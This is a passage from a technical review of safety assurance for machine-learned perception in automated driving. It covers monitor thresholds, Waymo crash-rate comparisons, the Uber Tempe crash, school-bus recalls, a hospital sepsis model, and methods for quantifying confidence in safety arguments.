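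The performance target limited the share of wrong detections among those accepted in each frame, averaged over all frames. Before computing any outcomes, Patel and Jung fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and two looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. They selected thresholds with Learn then Test, which guarantees with a stated probability that the limit holds for data like those used in the selection. They then applied each threshold unchanged in another condition, switching in both directions between near and far cars, clear weather and rain, and the two datasets with their separately trained detectors. A statistical test classed each result in the new condition as within the limit, above it or inconclusive.

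The data were insufficient to select any threshold for the 0.1% or 0.01% limit. The other three limits produced 240 outcomes across eight changes of condition, two scores and five random divisions of the same frames. When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, 168 outcomes were decisive. But successive frames are not independent, and when Patel and Jung counted each recording as one unit, only 5 outcomes were decisive. All five came from nuScenes and confirmed only the loosest limit, 10%.

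The shortage can be calculated from the zero-failure bound. At the 1% limit, the data must contain at least the following numbers of independent recordings for each condition, and the monitor must not have accepted a wrong detection in any of them.

| | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Needed to select a threshold | 299 |
| Needed to test it | 368 |
| Available in the nuScenes validation data | 150 |
| of these, rain in daylight | 24 |
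| Available in the KITTI validation data | 45 |

Selection and testing require separate data, so each condition needs 667 recordings in total. For a limit of 0.01%, the total would be about 67,000. A manufacturer can calculate these totals before it sends out any cars, and it can record rare conditions more often than they occur in normal driving.

The frame-based outcomes overstate the strength of the evidence, but they show how a threshold can go wrong. At the 1% limit, transferred thresholds that passed kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the condition where they were used did little better, with medians of at most 33%. A threshold can pass by rejecting nearly everything, because a frame without accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. If fewer than 1% of frames contain an accepted detection, the detector meets the limit even if all those detections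 are wrong. Patel and Jung therefore want every passing result to be reported with the share of correct detections kept.

Under four changes in conditions, the thresholds exceeded at least one limit when frames were treated as independent, and the share of wrong detections also rose.

| Change | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
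| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

AUROC, which measures how well a score separates wrong detections from correct ones, fell with distance but not in rain. In rain, a threshold chosen for the 10% limit still rejected about the same proportions of wrong and correct detections as in clear weather. But more detections were wrong before the monitor rejected any, and that alone is enough to raise the share of accepted detections that were wrong from 12% to 17%, the increase Patel and Jung measured. The per-frame average of this share rose more, from 9% to 17%, because the wrong detections were also distributed differently across frames. An engineer who checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the threshold worked as well in rain as in clear weather.

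A threshold set on nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI because boxes overlapped more closely there, which shifted the score. At the 10% limit, the threshold accepted 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. The detector exceeded even the 1% limit in all five divisions, although the score separated correct detections from wrong ones better on KITTI.

These results cover one type of detector and one class of object. The nuScenes networks had completed only about half of their usual training. The rain recordings differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the whole change. Patel and Jung suggest selecting a separate threshold for any condition in which the original one fails, or excluding that condition from the operational design domain. A separate threshold for rain requires a rain sensor, and the safety case must then allow for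 the sensor's errors.

### People the detector never reports

In the LiDAR study, rejected detections did not reach the planner, the program that plans the car's path. In the braking example, the same rule would be dangerous, because the car would discard an uncertain detection of a pedestrian and drive on. A rejection has to trigger a cautious reaction. Even that does not help a person the detector missed, because there is no detection to score. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of annotated cars that must reach the planner.

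Some monitors assess the whole scene instead. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained one to predict whether a detector had missed anyone in an image. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a sign of a miss. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

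| Share of people found in accepted images | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow or fog |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Best of three out-of-distribution detectors | 65.5% | 68.3% |
| New monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% |

On ordinary photographs, the out-of-distribution detectors were hardly better than no monitor, because most misses there were not caused by unfamiliar images. The new monitor removed more than half of the misses on these photographs, but only about a sixth in bad weather. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar kinds of images as well, but its results average 34.2% over six such kinds, most of them drawings and other artwork.

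The improvement on ordinary photographs may also come partly from rejecting crowded scenes, because an image with ten people is more likely to contain a miss than an image with one. The 5% excludes images that the monitor rejected for good reason, and there are many of these when the detector misses a third of all people. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in accepted images. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the extra time needed to run DINO alongside the detector.

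*TRIM* (2026) tracks a LiDAR detector's internal activity over several frames to find objects the detector has missed. On nuScenes, this separated failures from successes better than an otherwise equivalent single-frame monitor. Earlier frames can contain evidence that the current one lacks, such as a cyclist who has since disappeared behind a van. Both monitors depend on the detector's own features, so they can share its errors and would probably miss a person who leaves no trace in those features, although the multi-frame monitor also gets information from DINO.

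### The cost of false rejections

A monitor that rejects everything leaves no residual risk but makes the system unusable. Suppose the monitor of the braking car catches 90% of the misses and needlessly rejects 5% of all other encounters. In 10,000 encounters with 10 misses, it intervenes correctly 9 times and needlessly about 500 times, so about 1 intervention in 57 is justified. The monitor also runs when no pedestrian is present. If it needlessly rejects 5% of single images and the camera takes ten per second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce the number of alarms but delay the justified ones.

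Needless interventions can also cause harm, for instance when a car behind does not brake in time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) develops a monitor for cars that have stopped ahead. It counts needless interventions as a loss of availability and argues that the component should ideally be reliable enough to need no monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude from the runway trial that their monitors reduce availability too much for use in a safety-critical system.

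Bansal and colleagues used the simulator to test whether the safety layer stopped the car unnecessarily, placing the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The learned system alone completed all ten runs. With the original safety layer, the car completed only one, because it braked to a stop in the others. When the safety layer also used the learned system's lane detection, it released the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane instead of braking, and the car completed seven.

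In a separate simulator, the planning program received the position of an obstacle in the car's own lane before braking became necessary. The car then drove around the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. It did so only when the planner reacted early enough.

Using lane detection in the safety layer increases the risk if two errors coincide. If the learned system misses a stationary car and also places it in the wrong lane, the safety layer may release the accelerator when it should brake. Bansal and colleagues accept this risk because a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe, and their guarantee covers only errors in obstacle detection. A safety case for the whole car would still have to include the probability that the two errors occur together, and ten simulated runs are too few to show that this probability is small.

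## Records from deployed systems

A fleet in daily service produces far more evidence than ten simulated runs, and its records include each kind of situation as often as it occurs in use. Assessors therefore don't have to guess the operational profile, at least for places where the fleet has already driven. Crash rates measure the remaining risk in those conditions, and investigations of individual events can reveal a wrong assumption that no test was designed to check.

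### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

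The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. The most recent paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. In its update to March 2026, Waymo applied the method to 220.6 million miles, with the results below. They include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
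|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 6 | 81 | 93% | 84–97% |

Most of the counts can be calculated from the published rates and differences. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts, with the human rate taken as exact, so they reflect only random variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

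The data are clearly sufficient for the four outcomes in the table, provided the benchmark is sound, but not yet for some types of crash. For example, there were 8 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, against an expected 11. The figures for single cities also need careful interpretation. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious injuries for both Austin and Atlanta, but at the human rate its cars would have had only about 2.7 crashes with serious injuries in Austin and 1.2 in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 7% chance of having no such crashes in Austin and a 29% chance in Atlanta.

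Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo does not have enough miles to report deaths separately. At the national rate in the RAND calculation, human driving would result in about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the national rate.

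These rates describe whole cars, so they are only indirect evidence about a component. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. Education Week (2026) quotes the company as saying that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge. If so, the crash counts against the car's record even though its detector didn't miss her.

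### The dispute over the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also assumes that 32% are not reported to the police, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

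The human benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's crash rate does. Human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 2.03 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in its five cities range from 0.57 to 0.93. An error in the benchmark could therefore change a city's result considerably. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and that its intervals omit the uncertainty in the correction for unreported crashes.

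The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars, 22% met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo's driverless cars.

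On this basis, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. The difference in police-reportable crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo's figure of a 90% reduction in San Francisco is for injuries over a later, longer period, so both results can be right. How much safer the cars are there depends on which crashes are counted.

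Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' more basic objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that summary dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

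Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to measure how its cars affect present road safety, which is how researchers usually assess new safety technology. It also points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used newer cars as a second benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for the latest generation of those cars. Newer equipment therefore explains only a small part of the difference. The study does not separate attentive drivers from drunk or tired ones, and Waymo says nobody has reliable mileage figures for attentive drivers alone.

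The right benchmark depends on the acceptance criterion. If the safety case claims that the car is at least as safe as what it replaces, the average driver is a reasonable standard. If it claims that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, even a large advantage over the average driver is not enough to establish that.

Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for other companies, because American rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types for all reporting companies with the mix for human drivers. This can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share than among human drivers, but a dangerous fleet could have the same mix as a safe one.

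### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, so a missed detection did not cause the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct those 5.6 seconds.

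The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and a typical goal for its class. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the record of its earlier movement. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
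|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the movement record was gone |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
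| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but only the software's last prediction showed her crossing in front of the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. This was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had introduced to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The software braked hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By the end of the delay it could not, so the software did not plan to brake hard, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

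An earlier correct prediction would probably have let the car stop in time. The recorded speeds indicate that the car was about 50 metres from her when the software first classified her as a bicycle. Braking within the software's limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres.

The main gap was in the specification. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it could predict a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did here. Jaywalking is a known hazard, and the city had put up signs telling people not to cross at this spot.

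The classifier was also weak, but the table does not show whether better training data would have helped. The classifier's changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, but the software discarded this information by passing on only one label at a time. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement record when its classification changes.

Uber's safety argument relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency, but she was watching a television show on her phone. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the recordings that would have revealed this. It had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance during automated driving, which left no independent system to brake.

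### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and wait until it withdraws its stop sign. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle regulator.

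The software had long contained a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted the intentions of other road users. The software then sometimes classified a waiting car as obstructing the school bus and moved it on to clear the way. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, began installing a correction on 5 November and announced a recall of all 3,067 affected vehicles in December. There were no collisions.

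This gap, too, was mainly in the specification, which did not clearly put staying stopped for a school bus ahead of keeping out of its way. The conflict had no visible effect until the prediction software changed, and the tests before release evidently did not catch it. It could not have shown up in a crash rate either, because no crash occurred. The fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide release in mid-September and the end of the correction, based on the two million miles a week that NHTSA gives for that period.

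Some of the evidence came from outside Waymo. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Good Morning America reported that cameras on the district's buses had recorded them.

A case after the correction had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

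In this incident, the car stopped and queried a remote person, which is what one would want of an uncertain system. The weak point in the safety argument was the assumption that this person would give the right answer. An evaluation that checked only whether the software recognised its own uncertainty would have scored the encounter as a success.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet established the causes, so the original diagnosis may be correct but incomplete.

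In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain while it was still working on the software. It tightened its weather restrictions after cars drove into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA. It restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, according to another NHTSA notice.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Hospitals provide a clearer case of a model performing worse because it was moved to a new place. Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, built a model into its software that warns staff about patients at risk.

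In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 for outside tests of this first version.

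*Transforming sepsis management* attributes such losses to differences between hospitals in patients, medical practice and data quality. The gap was therefore partly in the data, but it was also in the argument, because many hospitals introduced the model without testing it on their own patients and so assumed that results from elsewhere would apply.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. This is much better than the Michigan result, although different hospitals and evaluation methods may explain part of the improvement. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were false. The study recommends validating the model at each hospital.

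Local validation would be necessary even if the AUROC were the same everywhere. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alert for 15% of other patients. At a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, 29% of the model's alerts are correct, but at one where only 2% develop it, 10% are correct. Staff there may start to ignore the alerts.

### What field records leave out

Most errors cause no harm, so they never enter a crash database. In the invented braking example, only 1 missed encounter in 100 ends in a collision. If the detector just met its requirement, a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 15,000 km a year, would have about 150 misses and 1.5 collisions a year. If the detector were ten times worse, the fleet would have about 1,500 misses and 15 collisions. A manufacturer that recorded every miss would notice the difference within weeks. A manufacturer that recorded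 only collisions would expect about one collision in the first month, which could easily be bad luck.

To record misses, the manufacturer needs a source other than the detector, such as a second sensor, a driver who brakes hard for no apparent reason, or a later image in which the detector finds someone who must have been visible before. A count of such cases can serve as a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold tied to one claim of the safety case. The bus cameras in Austin happened to provide an outside source, but most streets have none, so the number of reported incidents is a lower limit on the actual number. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a single incident, it considered earlier similar incidents likely simply because the fleet had driven so far.

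Fleet totals also combine many versions of the software, and an old version's record supports the current one only if the changes did no harm. More driving can partly solve this problem for frequent outcomes, because a single quarter then provides enough data for a comparison. Waymo's March and June figures differ by about 26 injury crashes over 50 million miles, compared with about 160 expected for human drivers, although the company may also have revised some earlier counts. For deaths, the fleet would have to drive for about 16 months at this pace without one, on unchanged software, to show that it matches the human rate.

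A record also cannot cover places where the system has not operated. Waymo states that the cities in its comparison have no significant snowfall, and the comparison excludes freeways. El Español reports that the company plans to start in Madrid in 2027 and in Toronto in 2028. The 271 million miles driven in five mostly warm cities provide hardly any direct evidence about safety in a Toronto winter. Keeping cars out of heavy rain is a sensible safety measure and will improve an operator's record, but it leaves the risk in heavy rain unknown.

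## Expert judgement and calculated confidence in a safety argument

Before the braking car goes on sale, someone at the manufacturer has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Suppose the file contains the clean test on 30,000 encounters, a trial in which the monitor caught all 29 of the detector's errors, a proof that the braking force is always sufficient, and a year of records from a dry city. Each item supports a different claim, and there is no common unit for combining them. Much of the file is also judgement. One engineer decided that the recorded streets resemble customers' streets, and another decided that the labels are reliable enough.

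Safety engineers can write down the reasons for and against trusting each step of the argument. They can also express their trust as numbers and calculate how much confidence the main claim deserves.

### Confidence arguments and defeaters

Hawkins and colleagues separate a safety argument from the reasons for trusting it. Their scheme marks each assertion that the argument relies on. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, each marked assertion gets its own confidence argument, which gives grounds for believing that the assertion is probably true, identifies the remaining doubts and shows that they are too small to cause concern.

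Many engineers record such doubts as defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or inadequately supported. The braking team's list might include the following.

| Point in the argument | Defeater | Team's response |
|---|---|---|
| Context: definition of "pedestrian" | It may leave out a child on a scooter. | Extend the definition and relabel the recordings. |
| Evidence: no misses in 30,000 encounters | The labellers may have overlooked the same half-hidden people as the detector. | A second group checks 3,000 encounters using LiDAR and finds nobody new. |
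| Inference: the result carries over to customers' cars | All the recordings come from one dry summer. | None yet. |

By the rule of three, the second response shows only that the labellers overlooked someone in at most 1 encounter in 1,000. If the detector missed all those people too, its miss rate could be ten times the limit. The defeater therefore remains open, and so does the one about the dry summer, which the team can address by collecting recordings in rain or restricting the function to dry weather.

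Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to the framework they presented in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its users must either refute each defeater or show that its risk is negligible and accept it as a residual doubt. Small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code may be acceptable when a hundred are not. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that actively searching for defeaters is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence for what one already believes.

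A list of defeaters still contains only what someone thought of, so the wheelchair users would be missing until an engineer noticed. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a qualitative defeater either refutes its claim or leaves it unchanged, so the argument cannot show that a claim has become somewhat stronger after months of good results.

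### Why multiplying confidence misleads

Suppose the main claim requires ten subclaims to be true, and the team is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10}=0.60$$

Without independence, confidence that all ten subclaims are true could be anywhere between 50% and 95%. It is 50% if no two subclaims can be false together, because the ten doubts of 5% then add up, and 95% if all ten are false in the same circumstances. A single batch of unrepresentative recordings could undermine several claims about a detector at once, so the team has little reason to choose the 60% that independence would give.

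Multiplication also gives a more detailed argument a lower result. If the team splits each subclaim into two and the assessors give their usual 95% to every part, the result falls to 36%, although neither the car nor the evidence has changed. Multiplication does not account for why the argument has several subclaims, either. Two different tests of one property should increase confidence in it, but multiplying their confidence values reduces that confidence.

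Bloomfield and Rushby once used multiplication, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend it for general use, because it produces very low values that hardly depend on how the argument is built.

### Counting doubts, Bayesian networks and belief functions

Baconian methods, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, count the doubts, or defeaters, that engineers have removed. The software in fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* marks one claim 15/29 because users have ruled out 15 of its 29 defeaters. This fraction is a useful record of progress, but it is not a probability. It gives a missing signature the same weight as missing winter data, and a team can raise its score by listing trivial doubts and then removing them.

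A Bayesian network can represent dependence between claims, with an arrow wherever the truth of one claim affects the probability of another. Assessors supply these conditional probabilities, and software calculates the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to assess how strongly a passed test supports the claim that a system is correct. The test oracle decides whether each test result counts as correct. The developers derive both the system and the oracle from one specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong. In their results, an incorrect system has a 33% chance of passing. This falls to 13% if the specification must first be shown to be easy to test.

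However, these results do not follow from the published inputs. The input table gives an incorrect system a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is faulty, but only a value of about 86% reproduces the results. With 30%, the chance of passing would be about 14% without the extra requirement and 8% with it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they invented the inputs and that the relationships matter more than the values. The discrepancy still illustrates how a wrong entry in a network can produce results that look plausible.

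Dempster–Shafer theory lets assessors leave part of their belief uncommitted. For example, an assessor could assign 0.6 to the claim that the recordings are representative and 0.1 to its opposite, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. The belief in the claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which includes the uncommitted part, is 0.9. With an ordinary probability, the assessor would have to divide the 0.3 between the claim and its opposite.

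The theory also has a rule for combining independent sources. If one source supports a claim with a belief of 0.6 and another with 0.5, and neither contains evidence against it, they leave 0.4 and 0.5 open. Together they leave $0.4\times0.5=0.2$ open, so the combined belief rises to 0.8. If both sources used the same recordings, this increase would be unjustified.

### The cone detector in Subjective Logic

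Subjective Logic extends these ideas and connects them with counts. An opinion about a claim consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. With $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

The constant $W$, usually 2, determines how quickly uncertainty falls as observations accumulate. An opinion also has a base rate $a$, the probability the assessor would assign without any observations. The expected probability is $b+a\,u$.

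Herd, Heinemann and colleagues apply this to a detector of traffic cones, part of a driving function that recognises motorway roadworks. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formulas give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

The tiny uncertainty depends only on the sample size. It would be the same if the detector had missed half the cones, or if all the images had come from one sunny afternoon. Copying every image ten times would reduce it to about a tenth. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add uncertainty by hand for doubts about matters such as dataset quality, but they give no rule for choosing the amount.

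That choice can outweigh all the test data. Suppose an assessor reserves 20% for doubt about the dataset and reduces the other values in proportion. The belief falls to 0.765 and the uncertainty rises to 0.201. The formula gives the same uncertainty for a sample of only 8 cones. Ten more successes would then halve the uncertainty, even though they are no evidence that the original images were representative.

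The belief of 0.956 is practically the share of cones found, not the probability that the detector is good enough. With 2,440 independent results, it would be almost certain that the detector meets a recall requirement of 90% but fails one of 97%.

### Lowering confidence at runtime

A claim that was well supported at release can become doubtful when roads, users or software change. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, introduced safety performance indicators to detect this. Lagging indicators count past harm or failures, such as accidents. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence detections, can give earlier warning.

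Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use the share of nearby cones that the cone detector misses in a video frame as its indicator. A frame breaches the threshold if the detector misses at least half of these cones. After every ten frames, the method calculates an opinion from the number of breaches and uses it to update the claim about the detector in two steps. It first adds the new evidence to the old. It then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the ten-frame opinion. With one breach in ten frames, this disbelief is 1/12.

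The table applies the rule to the two cone opinions above, with one breach in the next ten frames.

| Starting opinion | Belief before | After adding the counts only | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| With 20% doubt about the dataset | 0.765 | 0.832 | 0.763 |

The ordinary Bayesian update adds the counts. After thousands of earlier observations, one breach has no visible effect on belief in the claim. If the earlier evidence is weak, belief even rises, because nine good frames outweigh one bad one. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues depart from this rule because a breach may mean that the claim no longer holds, and they want confidence to fall at once.

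This quick reaction makes the result harder to interpret as a probability. The size of the penalty depends on the window length, which is arbitrary. One breach moves about 8% of the belief in a ten-frame window but only 1% in a hundred-frame window. The rule also does not always achieve its aim. If a claim starts with no evidence, ten frames with one breach raise its belief from 0 to about 0.69.

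Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly, and by the end both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start. In a stretch without breaches, belief grew steadily. Some uncertainty remained after a short night drive because it supplied few frames. The results confirm that the rule reacts as its designers intended, but the trials did not test whether the calculated confidence predicts later failures.

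The published procedure also counts a frame without any cones as a success, so driving along an empty road could increase confidence in a car's cone detector. The braking team would have to exclude frames without pedestrians, or they would account for most of the confidence in its pedestrian detector. The team would also need another way to count misses, because the position of every cone is known only in the simulator.

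### A separate estimate for each situation

CUBICS, the method behind the fog results at the start, keeps a separate Subjective Logic opinion for each combination of weather and time of day and weights these opinions by how often each combination occurs. For people in the public driving images, the weighted estimate of recall is 0.653, the same as when Herd and colleagues pool all the results. The match is expected because they took the frequencies from the same images.

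The weighted estimate, which treats situations separately, has an uncertainty of 0.0017, compared with 0.00008 for the pooled estimate. It is 21 times as uncertain because it includes doubt about rarely observed situations and about how often each situation occurs. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio is between 15 and 25. Even the weighted estimate's uncertainty omits doubt about whether the images represent the roads on which a customer will drive.

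Herd and colleagues also changed the base rate from a pessimistic 0.1 to an optimistic 0.9.

| Situation | Observations | Estimated recall, base rate 0.1 | Estimated recall, base rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, clear day | 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| People, fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 0.217 | 0.283 |
| Truck, foggy night | 1 | 0.067 | 0.600 |

The first two rows are published results, and the third comes from applying the formula to a single truck that the detector missed. In fog at dawn or dusk, the recall for people is poor whatever the base rate. For the truck, the assessor's assumption almost completely determines the answer. In such a case, the assessor needs either an independent justification for the assumption or a deliberately pessimistic assumption, as in conservative Bayesian inference.

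The method also requires knowing which situation the car is in. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each result between the possible situations. If the estimated probability is 80% for clear weather and 20% for fog, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in clear weather and 0.2 of a miss in fog. But if recall is 0.65 in clear weather and 0.25 in fog, a miss raises the probability of fog to about 35%, so the method assigns too few misses to fog.

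In another experiment, Herd and colleagues deliberately misassigned up to half of the clear-day results to a harder situation. They conclude that such mistakes blur the differences between situations but do not lead to overconfidence. However, the published formula suggests that they can lead to overconfidence. Moving only a tenth of the clear-day results into fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimated recall there from 0.25 to 0.63 and lower the uncertainty from 0.083 to less than 0.005.

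Defining situations in more detail quickly leaves too little data for each one. Six features with four values each give 4,096 situations, with an average of only six of the 24,650 labelled people per situation. Old observations also keep their full weight, so the estimates respond slowly if the detector's performance changes. Herd and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest grouping related situations and gradually discounting old data.

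### Implausible results

Critics had already questioned whether such calculations produce trustworthy results. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway repeated the published examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results remained plausible.

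One example, concerning a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, extended the argument to 21 hazards. It then replaced good evidence about one hazard with strong evidence that engineers had not eliminated that hazard.

| Version of the argument | Calculated support for "all hazards controlled" |
|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence | 0.80 |
| 21 hazards, strong evidence against the control of one | 0.77 |
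| Same evidence, with 19 of the other hazards merged into one | 0.08 |

The bad evidence barely affects the total because there is so much good evidence, so a manager who looked only at the total might not investigate it. Merging hazards on paper then changes the verdict, although the system and the evidence remain the same. For the braking car, a known failure to detect wheelchair users would matter little if the team listed twenty other kinds of pedestrian separately, but a great deal if it grouped those twenty together.

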